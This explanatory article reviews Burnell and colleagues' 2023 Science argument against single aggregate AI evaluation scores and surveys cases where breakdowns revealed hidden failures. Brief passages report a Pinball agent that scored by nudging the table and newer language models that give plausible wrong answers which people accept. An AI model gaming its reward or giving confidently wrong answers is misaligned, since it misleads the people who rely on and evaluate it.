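# "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI": the 2023 Science article on aggregate scores and instance-level results

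## What the article argued and how it was received

Researchers evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out what they can do and where they fail, and usually report the results as a single number, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a three-page article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that such numbers hide where systems fail. They wanted researchers to break down their results and publish them for every test example.

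### How an evaluation runs

In most areas of AI, evaluations follow the same steps. Developers build or train a system for some purpose, and testers then try it on relevant tasks. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a standard set that researchers use to compare many systems. Each task consists of instances, which are single test examples such as a photograph to classify or an exam question. The tester scores the system's output for every instance. The simplest score is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, but a score can also measure the system's speed, the quality of its output or the reward it collected. Finally, the tester combines the scores into one or a few aggregate metrics, numbers such as percentage accuracy that summarise many instances or tasks.

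Instance-level results list the output and score for every instance, one per row. Anyone who has them can compute a breakdown, which gives performance separately for groups of instances that share a feature, such as photographs taken at night. Burnell and colleagues call this granular reporting. A breakdown requires annotation, which means labeling each instance with the features that may affect performance.

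Some arithmetic shows what goes missing when only the average survives. If a test contains several groups of instances, the overall accuracy is

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ,

where each Aₖ is the accuracy on one group and each wₖ is that group's share of the test. An overall accuracy of 90% fits a system that scores 90% in every group. It fits just as well a system that is perfect on nine-tenths of the test and fails on everything else. And the shares are a choice of whoever assembled the test, so the average can move while the system stays the same.

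### Who wrote it, and what kind of article it is

Ryan Burnell, the first author, and four of his fifteen co-authors then worked at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) coordinated the group, according to the university's newsletter *¿Transparencia?* (2023). The group included cognitive scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as well as computer scientists. Three authors worked in industry: Jascha Sohl-Dickstein on Google's Brain team, and Murray Shanahan and Joel Leibo at DeepMind. Ellen Voorhees had retired from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

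The article ran in the Policy Forum, the section of *Science* for pieces on what research means for policy. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, in *Engaging policy in science writing*, quote the publisher's instruction to contributors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged." Many of these pieces also go through outside peer review. The article is an argument with fifteen references and no new experiment, so its strength depends on the cases and surveys it cites.

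Most of the article's sixteen authors had been working on the theme together for some time. Fourteen were involved in a July 2022 workshop in Vienna that opposed judging AI systems by aggregated metrics, and nine of those organised it. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022), in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)*, list three more on its programme committee, and the workshop's website, EBeM's *AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics* (2022), lists another two as speakers.

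### Why averages predict badly

Burnell and colleagues first argue that aggregate metrics make it hard to tell how a system will perform in a particular situation, though they grant that averages are useful for quick comparisons. Their opening example is a face classifier that was 90% accurate overall but erred far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

The problem with aggregate scores is worse when a benchmark mixes unlike tasks. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, contains more than 200 tasks, and its leaderboard (a public ranking of systems by score) averages across all of them. A plain average gives every task equal weight, so a task on understanding sports counts as much as one on causal reasoning. Researchers seldom explain such weighting decisions. As systems become more general, benchmarks have to cover a wider range of tasks, which makes the average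 less meaningful.

Some experimental support came from the group's earlier work. In *Not a Number*, a paper for a 2022 AI conference, Burnell, Burden and colleagues begin with two imaginary self-driving cars that have similar success rates. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. The first car is safe to use within known limits, but nobody could learn this from its success rate. They also imagine an agent that reaches its goal in 50 of 100 navigation trials, then add 1,000 trials with the goal right in front of it. If the agent passes all of those, its success rate rises to 95%, though it navigates no better than before.

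They then analysed real data from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents attempted tasks from animal-cognition research in a simulated arena. They used the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which an agent only has to reach a reward in the open. They labelled each instance with the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind. They also labelled two features that should not matter: the reward's colour, and whether it was to the left or the right. They used three-quarters of the data to predict success or failure on the rest. Predictions based on each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for a decision-tree model that used the agent's identity and all the labels.

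That comparison probably overstates the labels' benefit a little. The error rate seems to be calculated as if a forecaster who has only an average guesses at random in proportion to it, which is a poor way to use an average. Mean squared error, which measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities themselves, improved less, from 17.6% to 14.8%. The held-out quarter also came from the same competition, so the experiment provides little evidence about deployment in quite different settings. Still, the labels did help, and they required no new test runs.

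Burnell and colleagues blame the field's habits for researchers' continued reliance on averages. Researchers typically split an enormous dataset at random into training and test sets, and datasets of that size are often poorly curated and lack the labels needed to break down the results. Leaderboards and prize competitions reward whoever beats the current record. The big AI conferences impose tight page limits and fast turnaround. Most papers are about a new algorithm, and they use experimental results more to promote it than as a subject of study.

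### Why the missing results matter

The article's other complaint is that researchers rarely release instance-level results, which would let outsiders make their own breakdowns. It cites an analysis that found 4% of papers in top AI venues fully report their results. Without instance-level results, a researcher who wants to check a system for bias, debug it or judge its safety for a given use has to run the whole evaluation again. This gets more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow, so outsiders must either pay to reproduce results that already exist or trust the published score. In robotics and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the sequence of actions can also reveal a strategy that the final score doesn't show.

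Many platforms for sharing code and data already existed in 2023, so the obstacle was hardly technical. Cleaning, documenting and maintaining results is work that earns little credit. Many researchers also fear that someone will find flaws or biases in their system, or publish a finding from their data before they do.

### The four guidelines

The article's remedy fits in a box of four guidelines, addressed to researchers and organisations.

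1. **Report breakdowns, and explain the averages.** Researchers should show performance across every feature that they suspect, or that earlier work has shown, to make a difference. If they average, they should explain how and why. They should also describe the analyses they ran while exploring the results, which would let a reader see how many breakdowns they tried before settling on the ones in print.

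2. **Build benchmarks that vary the important features systematically, and annotate every instance.** Each benchmark should test a specific capability. A random split cannot guarantee coverage, because the test portion inherits whatever gaps the dataset has. The Animal-AI data illustrate this well: most rewards lay between 20 and 35 units from the agent, and none lay between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. The authors suggest generating instances by program, or adversarially, meaning that people or programs look for instances which trip up current systems.

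3. **Release every recorded result for each system on each instance.** That covers success or failure, response time, total reward and the trace, the step-by-step record of what the system did. Where researchers train and test repeatedly on different splits of the data, or try out many settings, they should ideally report each run and each split separately. The files can go into a paper's supplementary materials or a public repository.

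4. **Release the information on each test instance, including its correct label and all annotated features.** A table that records a failure on instance 4,017 is of little use to someone who cannot find out what instance 4,017 was.

The last guideline has a drawback that the article does not discuss. Test instances published with their answers can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, which researchers call contamination. Three months later, Burnell raised contamination in a summary of the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023). He described it as a separate problem with benchmarks and did not connect it to the release of test data.

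### Who was to act, and what the authors conceded

Ruhl and colleagues rated 220 Policy Forum articles on whether the authors took a clear position, named the people who should act and said what those people should do. Fewer than 27% of the articles met all three criteria. Burnell and colleagues' article probably would. They want reviewers and editors to ask for breakdowns when a paper has none, conferences to reconsider their page limits, and journals to put instance-level results into their reporting guidelines. A citable identifier for each set of results would give its producers credit when others use it. Funding agencies could make the release of instance-level results a condition of their grants. For policymakers, they suggest that MINIMAR, a proposed reporting standard for medical AI, could require breakdowns and an explanation of any averaging.

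"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" makes weaker recommendations for companies. Private organisations should "consider" such guidelines, and others could encourage them to share results whenever they publish a preprint or press release about an evaluation. The only measure with real force, the grant condition, does not affect a company that pays for its own research.

The article acknowledges that annotation is laborious, that breakdowns take up space, and that choosing the right features takes time and expertise, though statistical models can help find features that predict performance. It also warns that small slices of data can mislead. As a rough illustration, at 90% accuracy, a score on 1,000 instances has a standard error of about one percentage point, but a score on a slice of 50 has a standard error of more than four. Someone who tests 20 independent slices at the usual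 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. The article recommends using many diverse instances, correcting for multiple comparisons and, where possible, naming the important features in advance. This is sound advice, but using more instances also means more annotation.

The authors argue that the best way to present results depends on the context, and that researchers should weigh the resources a detailed analysis requires against the harm a failure could do. They accept that privacy or practical constraints will sometimes prevent the release of instance-level results, but think such cases are the exception. They point to psychology and medicine, where researchers share data under heavier privacy burdens, and to HELM, a language-model benchmark whose makers had released their instance-level results.

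### Reception in 2023

Much of the early attention came from the authors' own institutions. In the University of Leeds announcement *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, co-author Anthony Cohn warned that people "could end up trusting a system when they shouldn't." His example was a credit-card application system that matches past decisions very accurately but has a hidden bias against some minority of applicants. In the same announcement, Burnell complained of a "fixation" on improving aggregate metrics.

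In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* (2023), Melanie Mitchell, another co-author, went further than the article. She acknowledged that new publication practices cannot do everything, because so much AI development happens in industry. She mentioned the discussion about requiring regulatory approval, as the United States does for medical products, and said, "Perhaps that's the next step". The article asks policymakers to consider breakdowns of results when they write guidelines and safety standards, but it does not propose an approval regime.

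Both announcements also simplified the proposals. The Santa Fe text lists two, breakdowns and the release of results, and turns the request to reviewers and editors into a requirement by journals. The Leeds text mentions four guidelines but describes the same two. Both omit the demand to build benchmarks differently, which the authors had said must go "hand in hand" with the changes to reporting. A reader of either announcement would think the article was only a plea for openness and miss the authors' point that openness about a badly built benchmark has limited value.

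In *AI Benchmarks*, published by the technology outlet VentureBeat on 13 June, Dickson (2023) did mention new benchmarks, but also attributed criticisms to the article that it does not contain. Dickson wrote that the authors argue benchmarks may not account for uncertainty, ambiguity, adversarial inputs or the way systems interact with people. The article uses the word "adversarial" only to describe a way to generate test instances. These criticisms are reasonable, but they concern what benchmarks measure, whereas Burnell and colleagues wrote mainly about how researchers report the measurements.

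The interview in the same piece is more useful because Burnell applied the argument to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023 that the article never mentions. OpenAI had advertised that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but gave no details of the questions it got wrong. If those questions were important or came up often in practice, Burnell said, "we might not want to trust the system in such a high-stakes context". He argued only that the percentile could not show whether the model was fit for legal work.

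Companies such as OpenAI were moving from research to product development and believed they had to keep the construction of their models secret to stay ahead. Burnell did not think they were wrong, but he worried that the same culture of secrecy would tempt them to hide failures and cherry-pick good results. A company could publish which exam questions its model failed without revealing how it had built the model, so the commercial case for keeping the construction secret does not obviously justify withholding those results. Burnell wanted independent groups to have access to the systems and thought regulation was "probably an important piece of the puzzle".

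The article named cost as the main barrier to rerunning an evaluation. In his July summary for the Montreal institute, Burnell added that many companies were limiting access to their most advanced models, a barrier that more money cannot remove.

No one seems to have published a reply to the article or a criticism of it. That is weak evidence that readers agreed, since they could as easily have ignored a short opinion piece with modest requests as approved of it.

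## Cases in which a breakdown changed the picture

### Faces

The face classifier at the start of the *Science* article comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark, the US government's IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled each face for gender and for skin type on a six-point dermatological scale, and a dermatologist settled the skin types. For the analysis, Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", because a label based on a photograph can easily be one step off.

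| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Burnell and colleagues used figures for Face++, which correctly classified the gender of more than 99% of darker-skinned men but only about two-thirds of darker-skinned women. A breakdown by skin tone alone would have missed much of this problem, because error rates of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones suggest trouble with dark skin in general.

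Weighting the four Face++ error rates by the groups' shares should give back the overall error:

0.213 × 34.5 + 0.250 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 6.0 + 0.303 × 0.8 ≈ 9.2%.

That makes the accuracy about 91%, not the reported 90.0%. The same calculation reproduces the Microsoft and IBM totals to the decimal, so rounding probably doesn't explain the difference. The printed 6.0% for lighter-skinned women is probably wrong, since the program's other totals imply 9% or 10%. Anyone with the face-by-face results could quickly check this.

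Now take the shares in IJB-A, where darker-skinned women are only 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men are 59.4%:

0.044 × 34.5 + 0.160 × 0.7 + 0.202 × 6.0 + 0.594 × 0.8 ≈ 3.3%.

The same program would score about 97%, or 96% with the higher error rate for lighter-skinned women. This assumes that each group's error rate would be the same on the other photographs. The rates would probably differ, because the pictures in IJB-A vary far more in pose and lighting than official portraits do, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on such pictures. But the calculation shows how the mix of faces alone can change a score.

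Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal were less uniform than the others. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Face++ still misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned women. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A program with a true error rate of 10% would classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time.

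Both the 90% average and the breakdown that revealed the errors come from *Gender Shades*. The *Science* article is slightly misleading when it refers to a "subsequent breakdown", which suggests that the average was already public before the audit. None of the three companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks, so customers had neither an average nor a breakdown until the audit provided both.

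### Two hundred tasks, one score

The mix of faces in a test can be matched to the people on whom the software will be used, but BIG-bench's plain average over more than 200 tasks has no such natural target. Each task contributes at most half a point to a 100-point score. If a new version of a model loses 40 points on causal reasoning and gains 40 on sports understanding, its average doesn't change.

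Weighting every task equally can still weight abilities unequally. In a benchmark with ten tasks on wordplay and one on causal reasoning, wordplay counts ten times as much, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. Burnell and colleagues make this point with arithmetic and do not show a pair of models whose order changes under a different weighting.

### Puzzles about boundaries

The article overstates its evidence on spatial concepts, which comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to the article, "systems" did much worse on puzzles about boundaries than on puzzles about top and bottom, which suggests that the concept of a boundary is harder for them to learn.

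In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) tested only one program on these puzzles. The program, which was the runner-up in a 2020 competition, solved 4 of 14 top-and-bottom puzzles (29%) and 1 of 12 boundary puzzles (8%). If it were equally good at both concepts and solved five of the 26 puzzles, at least four of the five would come from the top-and-bottom group about one time in five. Odouard and Mitchell offered the numbers only as an illustration of their method. Mitchell also co-wrote the *Science* article, which omits that caution.

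*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), released a month after the *Science* article, tested 16 concepts with puzzles that had 30 test grids per concept, and the gap disappeared. The same program scored 47% and 30% on the two boundary concepts and 57%, 33% and 3% on three concepts of vertical position, so boundaries were no harder for it.

The larger benchmark did show a difference that is hard to explain by chance, between the 57% for top and bottom in two dimensions and the 3% for top and bottom in three. A breakdown with one row for "top and bottom" would have averaged these to 30% and hidden the difference. The new puzzles also separated the competition's two best programs, which had scored 21% and 19% on the original hidden test. On ConceptARC, the winner led by about 23 points per concept. Moskvichev and colleagues attribute the clearer separation to having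 deliberately made their puzzles easier.

Odouard and Mitchell had better evidence from another set of puzzles, RAVEN, which the *Science* article does not mention. RAVEN's multiple-choice problems are modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Two neural networks scored 73% and 89% on 10,000 ordinary test problems. They scored 49% and 62% on 210 handmade variations on the idea of sameness, and 44% and 68% on 80 variations on progression. Those drops are too large to be sampling error. However, the variations were designed to differ from the training problems, and Odouard and Mitchell had only their own judgement that people would find them easy.

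RAVEN also had a flaw that let networks score more than 90% when given only the answer choices, without the puzzle. Its makers had generated the wrong answers by altering the right one.

### The horse and the watermark

Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on its questioners' facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. In the *Science* article's example, an image classifier did something similar with pictures of horses.

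Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers with high accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier. To find out what each relied on, they took its output score f(x) for one image and traced it backwards through the model until every pixel p had a share Rₚ of the score. The shares add up to the whole:

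R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the older model's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

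Burnell and colleagues cite this case to show that instance-level analysis is "essential" for catching such shortcuts. They are right that someone had to look at single images, but a table of scores would not have been enough, because the model got the tagged horses right. Comparing results on tagged and untagged horses might well have exposed the shortcut if anyone had thought to label the tags, but the tags went unnoticed for almost a decade. Heatmaps of this kind also require access to the model, and none of the article's four guidelines includes releasing it.

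The article also exaggerates when it says the system had not really learned to identify horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that clusters heatmaps, and it found four strategies behind the older model's "horse" answers. Two relied on the tag and one on hurdles and other riding equipment, but the fourth relied on the horse and rider. The same program showed that the neural network used the padding at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye.

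Another example from Lapuschkin and colleagues fits the article's proposals better. A neural network trained on the video game Pinball beat human scores by repeatedly nudging the table, without using the flippers. They thought this would be hard to spot by watching the screen. A released log of the agent's button presses, which the guidelines ask for, would have made it fairly obvious.

### Breast cancer screening

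The article's last case is a 2020 study in *Nature* by McKinney and colleagues, in which an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. Burnell and colleagues report that the system still missed "various" cancers that all six radiologists caught, and that the researchers could not easily explain why. They conclude that people and AI have complementary strengths. But they give no count of the cancers that only the AI missed or only the AI found, so a reader cannot tell how much the two would gain from working together.

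A trial has since measured that gain. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with AI support or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10, so a human always had the chance to catch what the AI had missed. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

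The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). By the trial's own standard, this supports the claim that screening with AI is no worse, but it doesn't establish whether AI reduces interval cancers.

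For a health service choosing between two ways of reading mammograms, this average is more useful than a list of individual misses because it comes from a randomised comparison on the patients the service actually screens. Gommers and colleagues also planned breakdowns in advance, and most of them agreed with the overall result. The higher detection rate held across age groups and levels of breast density. For extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the figures as 71.1% with AI and 60% without. The higher rate also held for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

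*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial with a newer one, using past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The upgrade improved results mostly on cancers that screening was already catching, which a single combined detection rate would have hidden.

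Pooling unlike studies can mislead just as pooling unlike tasks can. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, combines the Swedish trial with two others and finds a cancer detection rate 1.13 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55. It advises readers not to use the figure. One trial had replaced a radiologist with AI and another had added AI to a single reader, so the average does not estimate the effect of either change.

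### What the breakdowns required

Burnell and colleagues presumably picked their cases because the breakdowns were striking. The cases prove that an average can hide a serious failure, but to estimate how often this happens, one would also need to count the breakdowns that revealed nothing.

The discoveries also took new work rather than a rereading of published scores. Odouard and Mitchell wrote new puzzles, and Lapuschkin and colleagues examined the models' internal workings. Buolamwini and Gebru needed skin-type labels, which no gender benchmark had, and they also collected new faces. By their count, IJB-A contains only about 22 darker-skinned women. Adience has about 160, enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in Face++, so released results on Adience might have sufficed once somebody had labelled the faces. The cases support the article's guideline on building and annotating benchmarks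 more strongly than its guideline on releasing results.

### Small slices and the cost of labels

The chance of at least one false alarm across 20 slices is 64%, so a sceptic could object that anyone who slices data finely enough will find something alarming.

This objection does little to weaken the face study, which had about 270 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. The gap between the two groups' Face++ error rates is more than ten times its standard error. The boundary puzzle result is not statistically significant even as a single test, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The Swedish trial is in between. Its difference in detection rates was a secondary outcome with a p-value of 0.031, which would miss the significance threshold after a strict correction for just two comparisons.

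The article's remedies, which include more instances and corrections for multiple comparisons, require a lot of labelled data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% in one group to 80% in another, a tester needs roughly 200 instances in each. If the tester makes 20 such comparisons and divides the 5% significance threshold by 20 to compensate, the number rises to about 370 per group, or about 7,500 across 20 groups. Combining features requires still more data, since ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, and Buolamwini and Gebru's 1,270 portraits would supply only about one face for each.

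Choosing features in advance limits the number of comparisons, but nobody would have listed "source tag in the lower left corner". A statistical model might find such a feature, but the tester would have to treat it as a hypothesis and check it on fresh instances.

Designing good instances and labeling them takes a lot of work. Moskvichev and colleagues wrote all their puzzles by hand because they doubted that a program could generate interesting variations on a concept unless it already understood the concept. They recruited hundreds of people to try the puzzles. The 415 whose answers they kept spent about 45 minutes each, or about 310 hours in total.

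Burnell and colleagues point out that even if results are released without feature labels, other researchers can add them later, provided they can get the test data. The original testers then don't have to anticipate every feature that might matter. Someone who suspects that source tags matter, for example, can label a few hundred horse photographs and check. This works only for features that can be recovered from the data. The Swedish trial did not collect information on race or ethnicity, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, so releasing its results for each woman would not allow the kind of comparison that Buolamwini and Gebru made with faces.

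## What later analyses of instance-level results found

Much of the later work on instance-level results uses HELM's, and it has found things that the first testers had not looked for.

### Grading the questions

Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, used instance-level results to examine the test questions instead of the models. They calculated two standard statistics from educational testing, using many models' scores on the same questions in OpenEval, an archive they had built partly from HELM.

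The first is difficulty, which is simply the average score on question i across all M models:

pᵢ = (x₁ᵢ + x₂ᵢ + … + x_Mᵢ) / M.

Here xₘᵢ is 1 if model m answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't. The name is confusing because a high value means an easy question.

The second is discrimination, which measures how well success on one question separates models that are strong on the rest of the test from weak ones. To calculate it, take each model's total score Sₘ, subtract its score on question i, and correlate what remains with the scores on question i:

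rᵢ = correlation of xₘᵢ with (Sₘ − xₘᵢ), across models.

Without the subtraction, the question would partly correlate with itself. A value near 1 means strong models get the question right and weak ones get it wrong. A value near zero means the question doesn't separate them. A negative value means weaker models do better, which may point to an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

Jiang and colleagues applied these measures to 72 models, all from after June 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam designed to be harder than the earlier MMLU. The average score was 80% or higher on at least 373 of the questions, so more than a third of the sample had become easy for these models. On another 22, every model got the same score, so those questions can't help rank the models. They can still be informative to a user, who may care that every model passes or fails a certain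 kind of question.

The older exam, MMLU, had a worse problem, because the 66 models tested averaged less than 20% on 144 of 567 questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. The average discrimination of those 144 questions was −0.02, so strong models did no better on them than weak ones. Wrong answer keys or tempting wrong options could explain this. Someone has to read the questions to find the cause, but the scores can be used to pick them out.

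These figures depend on which models were tested, so Jiang and colleagues recalculated them for MMLU-Pro on 1,000 random samples from a larger pool of 122 models. The new values correlated with the originals at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. That is reassuring, but models often share training data and are derived from the same earlier models, so these 122 provide less evidence than 122 unrelated ones would.

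Jiang and colleagues' most surprising result came from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. In a typical question from its basic deduction task, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of, ignoring irrelevant facts about other animals. Jiang and colleagues used factor analysis, which describes many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions, to look for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right. They found three groups, which largely matched the correct answers: "sheep", "wolf", and "mouse" or "cat". Only nine of the 1,021 questions in the published counts fell outside the group for their answer (the total is given as 1,000 in the text).

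If the models had differed mainly in their skill at deduction, the animal in the answer should not have mattered. Some models probably tend to name particular animals. A program that always answered "wolf" would score 33% without deducing anything, and nobody could tell this from its average. However, the groups reflect only differences between models. A model that answers every question correctly has no effect on them, so the result doesn't prove that none of the models could reason.

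A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro produced four dimensions that looked more like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, than like academic subjects. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to help label the dimensions and consider the interpretation exploratory. If it is right, the usual breakdown by subject combines questions that are hard for different reasons.

### Repeating an evaluation

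Two evaluations with the same name can give very different averages. Researchers have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B because they used different evaluation software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of such discrepancies in instance-level results as part of *Every Eval Ever*, a project to store evaluation results in a common format. They reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared each new score with the official one.

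On one reasoning benchmark, Pythia's official outputs were empty and HELM scored every one as zero, so the official average made a technical fault look like a lack of ability. In the rerun, the model produced answers and scored low, but above zero.

On another benchmark, Entity Matching, the official run and the rerun shared no test examples, even though both followed the same HELM recipe. Batzner and colleagues traced this to a change in row order somewhere in the data-processing software. A researcher who had only the two average scores could have compared them and drawn conclusions about the model without knowing that they came from different examples.

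On WikiFact, about 92% of the individual scores matched. Batzner and colleagues think the rest differed because of randomness in how the models generate text. If one score in twelve changes when the same test is repeated, a single failure in the released results may be due to chance. Reporting repeated runs separately, as the article requests, would help readers identify such cases. Batzner and colleagues also could not always determine why scores differed, because the official records lacked details of how the models had been run.

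### Errors on easy questions

The researchers who wrote the article have continued this line of work, mostly with new experiments rather than other people's released results. Three of them contributed to Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which tests whether improved models at least stop making mistakes on easy questions.

The team tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They phrased each question in 15 ways. They also scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They used a survey to calibrate these scores to the percentage of people expected to fail.

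Larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, and all models did worse as difficulty increased. But the gains came mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy tasks. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty level. The one clear exception to this weakness on easy questions was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Users who saw only an average score would have been right that GPT-4 had improved, but would have wrongly concluded that it was now reliable on easy tasks.

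Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also divided unsuccessful answers into wrong answers and "avoidant" ones, in which the model declined to answer or produced something that wasn't an answer. Early models often avoided questions, whereas later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the outputs frequently accepted wrong answers as correct. Even instance-level results don't show this change if they are scored the usual way, with 1 for correct and 0 for everything else. Researchers need the outputs as well as the scores to see it, which supports the article's request to release both.

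These models are now old, and the study did not cover models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its finding about easy questions may not hold for current systems.

### Predicting the next answer

A useful breakdown of results should help predict whether a system will succeed on a question it has not seen. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Four of the researchers also co-wrote the *Science* article.

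"General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power" introduced 18 rubrics. Each rates how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, from 0 to "5 or above". GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 labels. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Labelling this way is much cheaper than doing it by hand, but it only works for features that a language model can judge.

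The labels help to explain why a model's scores vary so much between benchmarks that supposedly test the same thing. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Their makers present both as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question has a demand of 2 for quantitative reasoning, while the harder problems reach 4 or 5. The model's estimated ability was 4.5, so it should solve about half of the questions at that level. Both scores are consistent with this ability, but neither could have been predicted from the other alone.

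To make predictions, the team trained a separate statistical model for each language model. Its inputs were the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The team compared these statistical models with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned LLaMA model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

They judged the predictors mainly by AUROC. This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the language model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy.

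| Questions to predict | Average accuracy alone | Demand labels | Fine-tuned LLaMA | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The labels beat average accuracy by a wide margin, but average accuracy is a weak baseline on AUROC. It gives every question the same chance of success, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. It does better on other measures. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would be right 84.3% of the time, but could not identify which questions o1 was more likely to get wrong.

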